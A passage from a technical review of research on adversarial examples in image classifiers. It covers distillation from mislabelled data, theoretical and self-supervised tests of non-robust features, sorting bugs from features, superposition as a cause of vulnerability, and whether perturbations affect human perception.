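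The damage comes from the roughly one thousand mislabelled pictures. Only its pixel noise distinguishes a mislabelled white square from the correctly labelled ones. To fit the wrong label, the network has to become sensitive to tiny differences in noise, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity everywhere. After a single pass through the training data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust. The effect requires both pixel noise and wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke later described the same pressure in a theorem, proving that a model that fits noisy labels must be sensitive to small changes in its input unless it has a great many parameters.

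Engstrom and colleagues called this a neat demonstration of something they already accepted, that overfitting alone can make a network vulnerable. It proves that adversarial examples can arise without useful, non-robust features. But because it used black and white squares, it doesn't show how much overfitting contributes when the training images are photographs.

### Copying the first network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, which gave 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. He then kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, unaltered and with the network's incorrect labels. A new network trained on these alone scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

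In a stranger experiment, Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on these labelled pictures, classified real digits with 91.0% accuracy. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match MNIST raised this to 94.5%.

Wallace described all this as distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. A network's errors contain information about how it works, and a second network can learn some of it from them. On his reading, D_rand and D_det are special cases in which the errors come from an attack.

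Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network must be learning the same features as the first, as they had claimed. They argued that it can't be copying the first network's weights, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs. They also suggested how ordinary features could explain Wallace's CIFAR-10 result. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on such labels then learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true.

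That explanation also shows why Wallace's experiment doesn't account for D_det. His wrong labels agree with a visible clue in the picture that is reliable, whereas in D_det the visible clue is misleading. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples are a further problem for distillation, because their labels also match the first network's answers, yet a second network learns nothing useful from them.

One of Wallace's demonstrations does separate copying from features. He randomly labelled 32 random points in a square, so there was no pattern to learn, and trained a small network to memorise the labels. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, correctly predicted 23 of the 32 original labels. Coin flips would do at least as well about 1% of the time. So perturbations can pass on what a network has memorised. But Wallace tested the second network on the memorised points,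 whereas the D_det networks were tested on photographs that no network had trained on.

### A theory of learning from perturbations

Distillation and features come close to being the same thing in the mathematics. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assumed that the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are nearly orthogonal, which means that the inner product of any two is close to zero. After long enough training, the network labels a new image $z$ by the sign of

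$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

The network in effect measures how similar $z$ is to each training image and adds up the results, counting one class as positive and the other as negative. The weights $\lambda_n$ are all positive.

The best L2 perturbation follows the gradient of this sum, which is $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$. The perturbation is therefore a weighted blend of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted, but it would look like noise to a person.

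Now suppose that a second network learns from the perturbed images with new labels $t_n$. Its answer is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}$$

where $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's weights. The first part comes from the visible pictures and their new labels. The second part is the first network's own answer, multiplied by a positive number. If the new labels are random, the contributions to the first part mostly cancel. For an image weakly related to all the training images, the first part grows no faster than $d/N$ and the second grows as $d/\sqrt{N}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With enough images the second part wins, and the two networks agree. Exceptions occur when $z$ closely resembles a few particular training images.

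The argument covers only the experiment with random labels, which is the weaker of the two. With two classes, the equivalent of D_det flips every label. The first part then pulls towards the wrong answer instead of cancelling, and Kumano and colleagues handle that case only by adding an assumption about which features standard networks use. The orthogonality condition is also very strict. For 50,000 images of equal length, it requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/150,000, and photographs are far more alike than that.

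*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed the condition and allowed any data distribution, any budget and ordinary gradient perturbations, but its hidden layer must be so wide that training hardly moves the weights. The required width grows with $d^2$, which for CIFAR-10 is over 9 million before other factors, although about 100 units were enough in the paper's experiments with Gaussian data. Perturbations are again weighted sums of the training images, plus a remainder. The two networks give the same answer to an input if two simplified formulas, one for each network, are far enough from zero and have the same sign there. Requiring the same sign assumes part of the agreement that the theorem is meant to explain.

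Both papers prove that the second network imitates the first, but not that the first is correct. If the first network had fitted noise, its perturbations would contain that noise. The theory therefore supports Wallace's description of the mechanism, in which perturbations pass on what a network has learned. It also fits Engstrom and colleagues' reply, because what the CIFAR-10 networks had learned held for new photographs, and so what the second network learned from their perturbations did too.

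### Networks trained without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features predict labels but deny that this makes them real. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network learns to associate it with a class. They argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks trained in other ways.

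They tried three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of a picture belong together. Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove added noise. They then used labels to fit a linear classifier to each network's internal features and measured its accuracy on test images.

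The training sets came from Ilyas and colleagues' filtering procedure, which used an adversarially trained network to make the "robust" set and a standard network to make the "non-robust" set. Li and colleagues then divided each method's accuracy after training on these sets by its accuracy after training on ordinary images, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

| Dataset and training method | Robust set | Non-robust set |
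|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, lowest score of any method | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, with labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The non-robust set lost much more of its usefulness than the robust set when the training method changed. The same happened in the other direction, where non-robust patterns taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning, but 18.7% with ordinary supervised training and 10.1% with masked image modelling. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design stayed the same.

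This is probably not a fair test of whether a feature is real. A backdoor mark doesn't occur in ordinary photographs, so a network that had learned only the mark would have to guess on them. The networks trained on D_det did much better than guessing on ordinary photographs, so the comparison fails on the point in dispute.

The two training sets also differ in how far the procedure could change their images. Li and colleagues set no limit for the robust set but kept changes for the non-robust set within an L2 distance of 0.5. Learning a pattern that contributes almost nothing to the pixel values barely improves a network's ability to fill in gaps or remove noise, but it does help a network predict labels that depend on that pattern. The low scores may therefore reflect how faint the non-robust patterns are, and a fairer comparison would make the robust patterns equally faint.

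Some of the value remained. Li and colleagues report 78.5% accuracy for contrastive learning on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a score of 0.43 corresponds to about 34% accuracy, more than three times chance. Part of the poor transfer also comes from the form of the attack. Perturbations that maximised the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but those that maximised a simplified version of that loss lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between training methods isn't absolute.

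Their experiments do limit the claim that non-robust features belong to the data. A pattern may be present in the images and predict the label, but whether a network learns it depends on the training objective. Engstrom and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that it also depends on the network's design. The experiments also narrow the explanation of transfer, because shared features can only explain why adversarial examples pass between networks whose training leads them to learn the same features.

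The patterns look like noise to people, but that is weaker evidence against their being real features than it may seem. In another of the *Distill* comments, Hendrycks and Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from only their high-frequency part, the fine detail that people find meaningless. That detail comes straight from the photographs, with no attack involved.

Li and colleagues also retested the robustified images. With standard training and an L2 budget of 0.5, they measured 18.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported with PGD. Under an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows perturbations with L2 lengths up to 0.87, similar networks scored about 12%. Contrastive learning on a robustified set gave 0.23% robust accuracy. They concluded that changing the data alone cannot make a network reliably robust, and that the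 model has flaws of its own.

### Pieces of larger patterns

Non-robust features might be more familiar to people than the noise-like perturbations suggest. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a part predicts the class because it belongs to the object, but it is small enough for a slight perturbation to imitate or erase. Alternatively, non-robust features might respond to accidental patterns in the dataset that have nothing to do with the object.

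To decide between these, they trained networks on mislabelled sets like D_rand and D_det, which should teach only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images filtered through an adversarially trained network so that only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a network trained on D_rand would score at chance, and one trained on D_det would score below chance.

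Across filters of four different strengths, the networks trained on random labels scored between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and those trained on fixed wrong labels scored between 11% and 14%. ImageNet-9 is a set of small ImageNet pictures in nine categories, and Springer and colleagues put chance there at 11%. On it, the networks trained on random labels scored between 24% and 31%, and those trained on fixed wrong labels scored between 22% and 24%.

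The results are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. Leakage may have raised the scores for random labels, and the CIFAR-10 scores for fixed labels are only just above chance. The 11% baseline for ImageNet-9 may be too low if the test images are unbalanced, because ImageNet-9 has the same nine categories as Restricted ImageNet, in which more than half of the original classes are dog breeds. The design also depends on the filter having removed every non-robust feature from the test images.

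If the proposal is right, deleting non-robust features from a network would also damage its representation of meaningful ones. The proposal also implies that perturbations made on a robust network should transfer better than those made on a standard one, because they change patterns that more networks share. Springer and colleagues report that perturbations made on robust networks do transfer better.

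### Sorting bugs from features

By 2019 both sides agreed that some adversarial examples exploit features and others exploit bugs. Crawford and colleagues tried to find out which kind attacks actually produce. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same design and procedure but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' predicted probabilities. They then compared that average for the original image $x$, with label $y$, and for the adversarial version $x'$, with target label $t$:

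$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the averaged prediction, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. $\rho_{y,t}$ is the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the four networks' averaged prediction as much as switching between ordinary images of the two classes, such as a dog and a frog. A score near 0 means that the prediction hardly changes, so the perturbation exploits a quirk of the one network under attack.

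As a check, Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Examples from ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Of the examples built by Nakkiran's method, which score low on the measure, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% returned to the correct label. Bugs seem to be narrow regions that a small disturbance can push an image out of.

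The table shows results for two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under targeted PGD with 100 steps. A successful adversarial example counts as a likely bug if its score is below 0.1.

| L∞ budget | Standard network: accuracy under attack | Standard network: likely bugs | Adversarially trained: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained: likely bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
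| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most of the successful attacks on the standard network look like bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none do at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training moves the same pattern to larger budgets, so it appears to protect against both weaknesses. The shares depend on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%.

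Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that finds weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little, affects only one of the weaknesses. It cut the share of likely bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest L∞ perturbation needed to alter the features that the networks share stayed at 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. This is evidence that the two kinds of weakness are distinct.

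Crawford and colleagues also answer Li and colleagues' argument from the robustified images. At 8/255, a network with standard training on these images was 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. If the images had been filtered to contain only robust features, the network's remaining failures should be bugs, but only 9.6% were. The network had apparently learned fragile features that the filter left in, so its weakness is due to a poor filter and is not evidence that robust features are insufficient.

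That answer counts against Springer and colleagues' test, which needs a filter that cleanly separates robust features from fragile ones, but it supports their conclusion. Crawford and colleagues suggest that a robust feature may consist of many useful, fragile ones. If so, no filter could separate the two.

The measure can misclassify patterns. It treats whatever the comparison networks share as a feature of the data, but the networks also share a design, a training procedure and training images. Sharing training images made transfer much stronger in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, so some of what counts as a feature here could be overfitting to a common training set. The measure would count a genuine pattern as a bug if only one of the networks had learned it.

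The shares also cover only the perturbations that PGD finds, not all those that exist. At 8/255, only 0.2% of PGD's successful attacks on the standard network looked like bugs. But at the same budget, Nakkiran's search found perturbations that fooled a standard network 98.6% of the time and almost never transferred.

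## Could the cause be the way networks pack features together?

The debate over features focused on what the perturbations contain, with little attention to how a network stores the patterns it has learned. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then interfere with one another, and an attacker may be able to exploit the interference.

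Ilyas and colleagues called any function of the image a feature, and considered it useful if it predicted the label. Researchers who study superposition use the word slightly differently, to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. This direction need not match any single unit, which is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random directions looked as meaningful as individual units.

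### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units, so its activations form a point in a plane, but it has to represent three features. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0) \qquad v_2 = \Big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big) \qquad v_3 = \Big(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer stores the sum $a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. The next layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of this sum with the feature's direction:

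$$\text{reading of feature } j = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \langle v_i, v_j\rangle$$

The second term is the interference. Here the inner product of any two directions is −1/2, so if only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Feature 1 has lowered the other two readings, which does no harm if the next layer sets negative readings to zero, as most units do.

If features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, the reading for each is only 1/2. If all three are present, the sum is zero and all information about them is lost. Packing therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

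An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary data seldom contain. Under an L2 budget of ε, the most efficient way to raise the reading of feature 1 is to change the three features in the proportions 1, −1/2 and −1/2. This raises the reading by about 1.22ε, compared with ε if the features didn't interfere. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the reading can rise by 2ε.

### Small changes that add up

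The effect is much larger with many features. Suppose a layer with 400 units represents a target feature and 1,000 others, each of which has an inner product of 0.05 or −0.05 with the target. Random directions in 400 dimensions typically overlap by about that much. If an attacker shifts each of the 1,000 features by only 0.02, up or down according to the sign of its overlap, the target's reading rises by

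$$1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 1$$

This is the same change the target feature would cause at full strength, although the attacker hasn't touched that feature. If the shifts had random signs, they would typically change the reading by only about 0.03. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, with overlaps between features in place of weights.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the errors can build up across layers, because each false reading becomes an input to the next layer. They also use the sum to explain why perturbations look like noise. A person would recognise nothing in a perturbation that slightly changes hundreds of features unrelated to the target or to each other.

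### Toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then try to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The columns of $W$ are the directions of the features, so the matrix $W^{\top}W$ contains the overlap between every pair of features. With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on sparsity. When features were often present together, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon.

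Elhage and colleagues measured vulnerability using perturbations with an L2 length of up to a tenth of the average input's. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. More data would not remove this weakness, because when features are sparse, packing them together is the best strategy even with unlimited data. But they were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

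Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the test with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and found the same rise in vulnerability under a gradient attack, except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other. Sparsity also changes the test data, but they argue this should make the packed networks look less vulnerable, because an attack has fewer active features to exploit.

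They then tested the reverse, training new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the standard one had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. Elhage and colleagues had already seen adversarial training reduce superposition in a brief trial, though they needed perturbations 80% as long as the input to eliminate it. Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

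### Evidence from a real image network

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and three adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each set of activations from a few of them. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error when the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time.

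They infer that the robust networks have less superposition, and say they can think of no other change that would lower the error. A robust network might instead use fewer features for each image. Eight directions would then capture more of its activations even if its features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted how many dictionary directions an image activates. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary images and 351 for images altered by PGD, which is consistent with attacks working by disturbing many features. But the average was only 128 for images altered by one-step attacks, which can also fool standard networks. The higher count for PGD may also arise because an autoencoder trained on ordinary images needs more directions for any unusual input.

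In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis changed superposition and saw robustness change in response. They had no way to directly change how a real network packs features together, so in ResNet-18 they could only change robustness and look for an effect on superposition. This leaves untested the step that matters most for the causal claim, which is whether changing superposition in a real network changes its robustness.

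### Predicting the perturbation

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) asked whether the overlaps between features predict which perturbation an attack will find. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore recompute the correct label exactly after every perturbation, which nobody can do for photographs.

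A network compresses the evidence into a few dimensions before choosing a class. If each class $i$ has a direction $v_i$, the best L2 perturbation for changing the answer from class $j$ to class $k$ alters the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to

$$\langle v_i,\ v_k - v_j \rangle$$

Suppose three classes are represented in a plane by the vectors $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41. The evidence for class 3 changes most, although class 3 is neither the original class nor the target. If $v_3$ were $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ instead, the evidence for class 3 would not change.

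PGD's perturbations closely matched those the formula predicted, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

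Networks with more features might be easier to fool simply because the attacker has more features to manipulate. Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes and the number of dimensions separately, which helps to check this. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
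| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions, but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. Because the two class counts are similar, tight packing is a more likely cause of the difference than the number of classes.

The task also offers an explanation of transfer that Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022. Networks tend to arrange features so that the ones that often occur together interfere little, so correlations in the data limit the possible arrangements. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps between features, and so the same best perturbations. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, perturbations transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time. The rate was 33% when classes were correlated in pairs and 98% when the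 correlations linked all the classes in a ring.

### Packing in image classifiers

Some packing is unavoidable in ordinary classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers. To vary the packing, they trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. "Match" in the table is the correlation between how much a perturbation changes each class score and the change predicted from the overlaps, excluding the original and target classes.

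| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Match | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the attack well when the layer is narrow. Part of this follows from the algebra. If all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, an attack that changes one score also changes most of the others in a fixed pattern.

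Reducing the overlap by widening the layer from 2 to 10 raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. But among the images each network originally got right, the share it still got right under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues read the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that a lack of capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. The result also shows that packing in the last layer did not make these networks easy to fool, though packing in earlier layers may have.

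They then removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's internal representation fell from 29 to 6, and the match rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay can therefore produce the same packing without a narrow layer. But with the weakest penalty, the overlaps again predicted little about the attack. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

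Superposition also has to account for D_det, the mislabelled training set from which networks learned to classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. But if a perturbation towards "cat" changed only features unrelated to cats, a new network trained on it would associate those features with the label and still not recognise cats. Stevinson and colleagues' formula may offer a better answer, because in it the best perturbation also adds genuine evidence for the target class. A new network could learn from that evidence, but then the features account would be right about what the network learned.

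### Which way does the cause run?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack and so reduces superposition.

He tested this in the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He chose 30 features in advance to be robust and multiplied them by 6, then multiplied the other 70, the non-robust ones, by 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, a network with standard training kept all 100.

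The result is clean largely because of the experiment's design. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1 for these data. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could erase or fake it completely. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the squared error that the network is trained to minimise. An error the size of a strong feature adds 900 times as much as an error the size of a weak one. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only weak, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features also had to predict a class.

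If Elimadi is right, the two accounts are compatible, but one of Gorton and Lewis's arguments becomes weaker. They took the fall in superposition after adversarial training as evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. In Elimadi's account, the network becomes robust by giving up fragile features, and the looser packing is a side effect. The features account could then predict the same fall even if interference did no harm, so the ResNet-18 evidence would fit either account. The result of the toy experiments that changed the packing directly would still stand.

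The fall isn't universal. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the features a layer effectively uses:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. The ratio of $F$ to the number of units measures superposition.

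In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the number of effective features in early layers by up to half but raised it up to fourfold in deep layers. In smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the number tended to rise with two classes and fall with ten. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't. That contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires less packing.

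This result may not contradict Gorton and Lewis's measurements, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes put much more pressure on a ResNet-18 to pack features together than CIFAR-10's ten. The count is also only a proxy that depends on how well the autoencoder works. The perturbation budgets used in training ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. If these are L∞ limits on the 0-to-1 scale, even the smallest is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

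Comparing networks of different shapes is another possible test. If dense packing within layers causes vulnerability, one might expect deep, narrow networks to be easier to fool than shallow, wide ones with similar accuracy and the same number of parameters. Huang and colleagues reportedly found the opposite in 2022. The comparison is hard to interpret without measuring superposition in both kinds of network. A narrow layer has to carry more information per unit to represent everything a wide one does, but a deep network can spread its features over more layers, so it isn't necessarily more tightly packed.

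## Do people respond to the same perturbations?

In the features account, perturbations contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have tested this and found three effects that are often treated as one. People can guess which label a network gave to an image. Perturbations can make people slightly more likely to pick the network's label when they have to choose. Perturbations can also make people report the wrong object. Only this last effect resembles what happens to a network. The three were found with different kinds of images and very different limits on perturbation size.

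### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people pictures that a network had labelled strangely and asked most participants to guess the network's label. They ran eight experiments online, seven with 200 people each and one with 400. The pictures stayed on the screen until people answered.

Five of the experiments used "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network labels as familiar objects. These aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they have no correct label to preserve. In one experiment, people saw 48 such patterns and chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the alternative was AlexNet's own second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel",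 91% of people tended to prefer its first choice.

Another group answered the question "What is this?" by choosing from all 48 labels. Of these people, 90% agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. But chance here is about 2%, so a person could exceed that while disagreeing with AlexNet about most of the pictures.

The other three experiments used altered images of recognisable things: handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures. Between 83% and 89% of people guessed the network's label more often than chance. The changes were easy to see, and for the digits people had to name a digit other than the original. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda. They add that people may miss such tiny changes because their eyesight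 is limited, and that this would reveal little about how they recognise objects.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the results and found that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. They think people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. For example, if a picture shows an orange-yellow blob and the choices are "bagel" and "pinwheel", colour alone is enough to choose between them.

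They then ran five experiments of their own, varying the images, the alternative answers, the method of attack and the network's training data. Once they controlled for these factors, people's agreement with the networks fell to near chance. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom chose it, especially if the alternatives shared the image's superficial features. The 74% figure therefore depends heavily on which images and alternative answers the experimenters chose.

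Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, and they don't claim that their participants saw bagels. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, but nobody takes it for one. A classifier has to give some label and cannot express this difference. A person who guesses the network's label correctly may therefore have only noticed a resemblance.

### Glimpses of less than a tenth of a second

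In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tried to change what people thought they had seen. They computed each perturbation on ten networks, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to transfer to another. They also put a blurring layer in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. The L∞ budget was 32 of the 255 steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and people could see the changes.

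Thirty-eight people took part in the laboratory experiment. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise to interrupt further processing. People then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers wanted the task to be hard enough for a small effect to show. They also hoped that a brief glimpse would limit the brain's use of feedback connections, which the networks lacked.

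A drop in people's accuracy might mean only that the perturbation had degraded the image. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same image. The flipped perturbation had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most people made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables.

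In another condition, neither of the two available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a budget of 40 steps, and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups of images, they chose the attack's target class more than half the time. Degrading the image alone could not produce this preference. The effect was clear when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

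Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). They present this as their first experiment, but the participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues, both in total and for every pair of classes, and several researchers worked on both papers. It is probably the same data, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

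Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would still see the correct object. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave about 50 people as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs in perturbed images. Most answers were right, as Elsayed and colleagues had expected, but people still made more errors with the upright perturbations (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the upright perturbations may work partly by covering up the details that distinguish the two animals.

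### Small biases without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided large perturbations and brief glimpses by asking people to compare two versions of the same photograph. People saw the versions side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. Both versions showed the same object, so people couldn't choose by identifying it. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255, and each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants, recruited online.

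The experiments differed in what the two versions were.

| One version | The other version | Chose the version the networks favoured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like | The same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat" | The same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | 55–57% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat" | The same object perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% |

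The classes in the table are examples, and guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, the attack might have sharpened one picture and blurred the other. In the second, people might have picked whichever picture looked more distorted. The third experiment answers both objections, because people saw the same kind of pair whether they were asked about cats or trucks, and their choices changed with the question. Its weakness is that the question is strange, and people asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may interpret the task in different ways.

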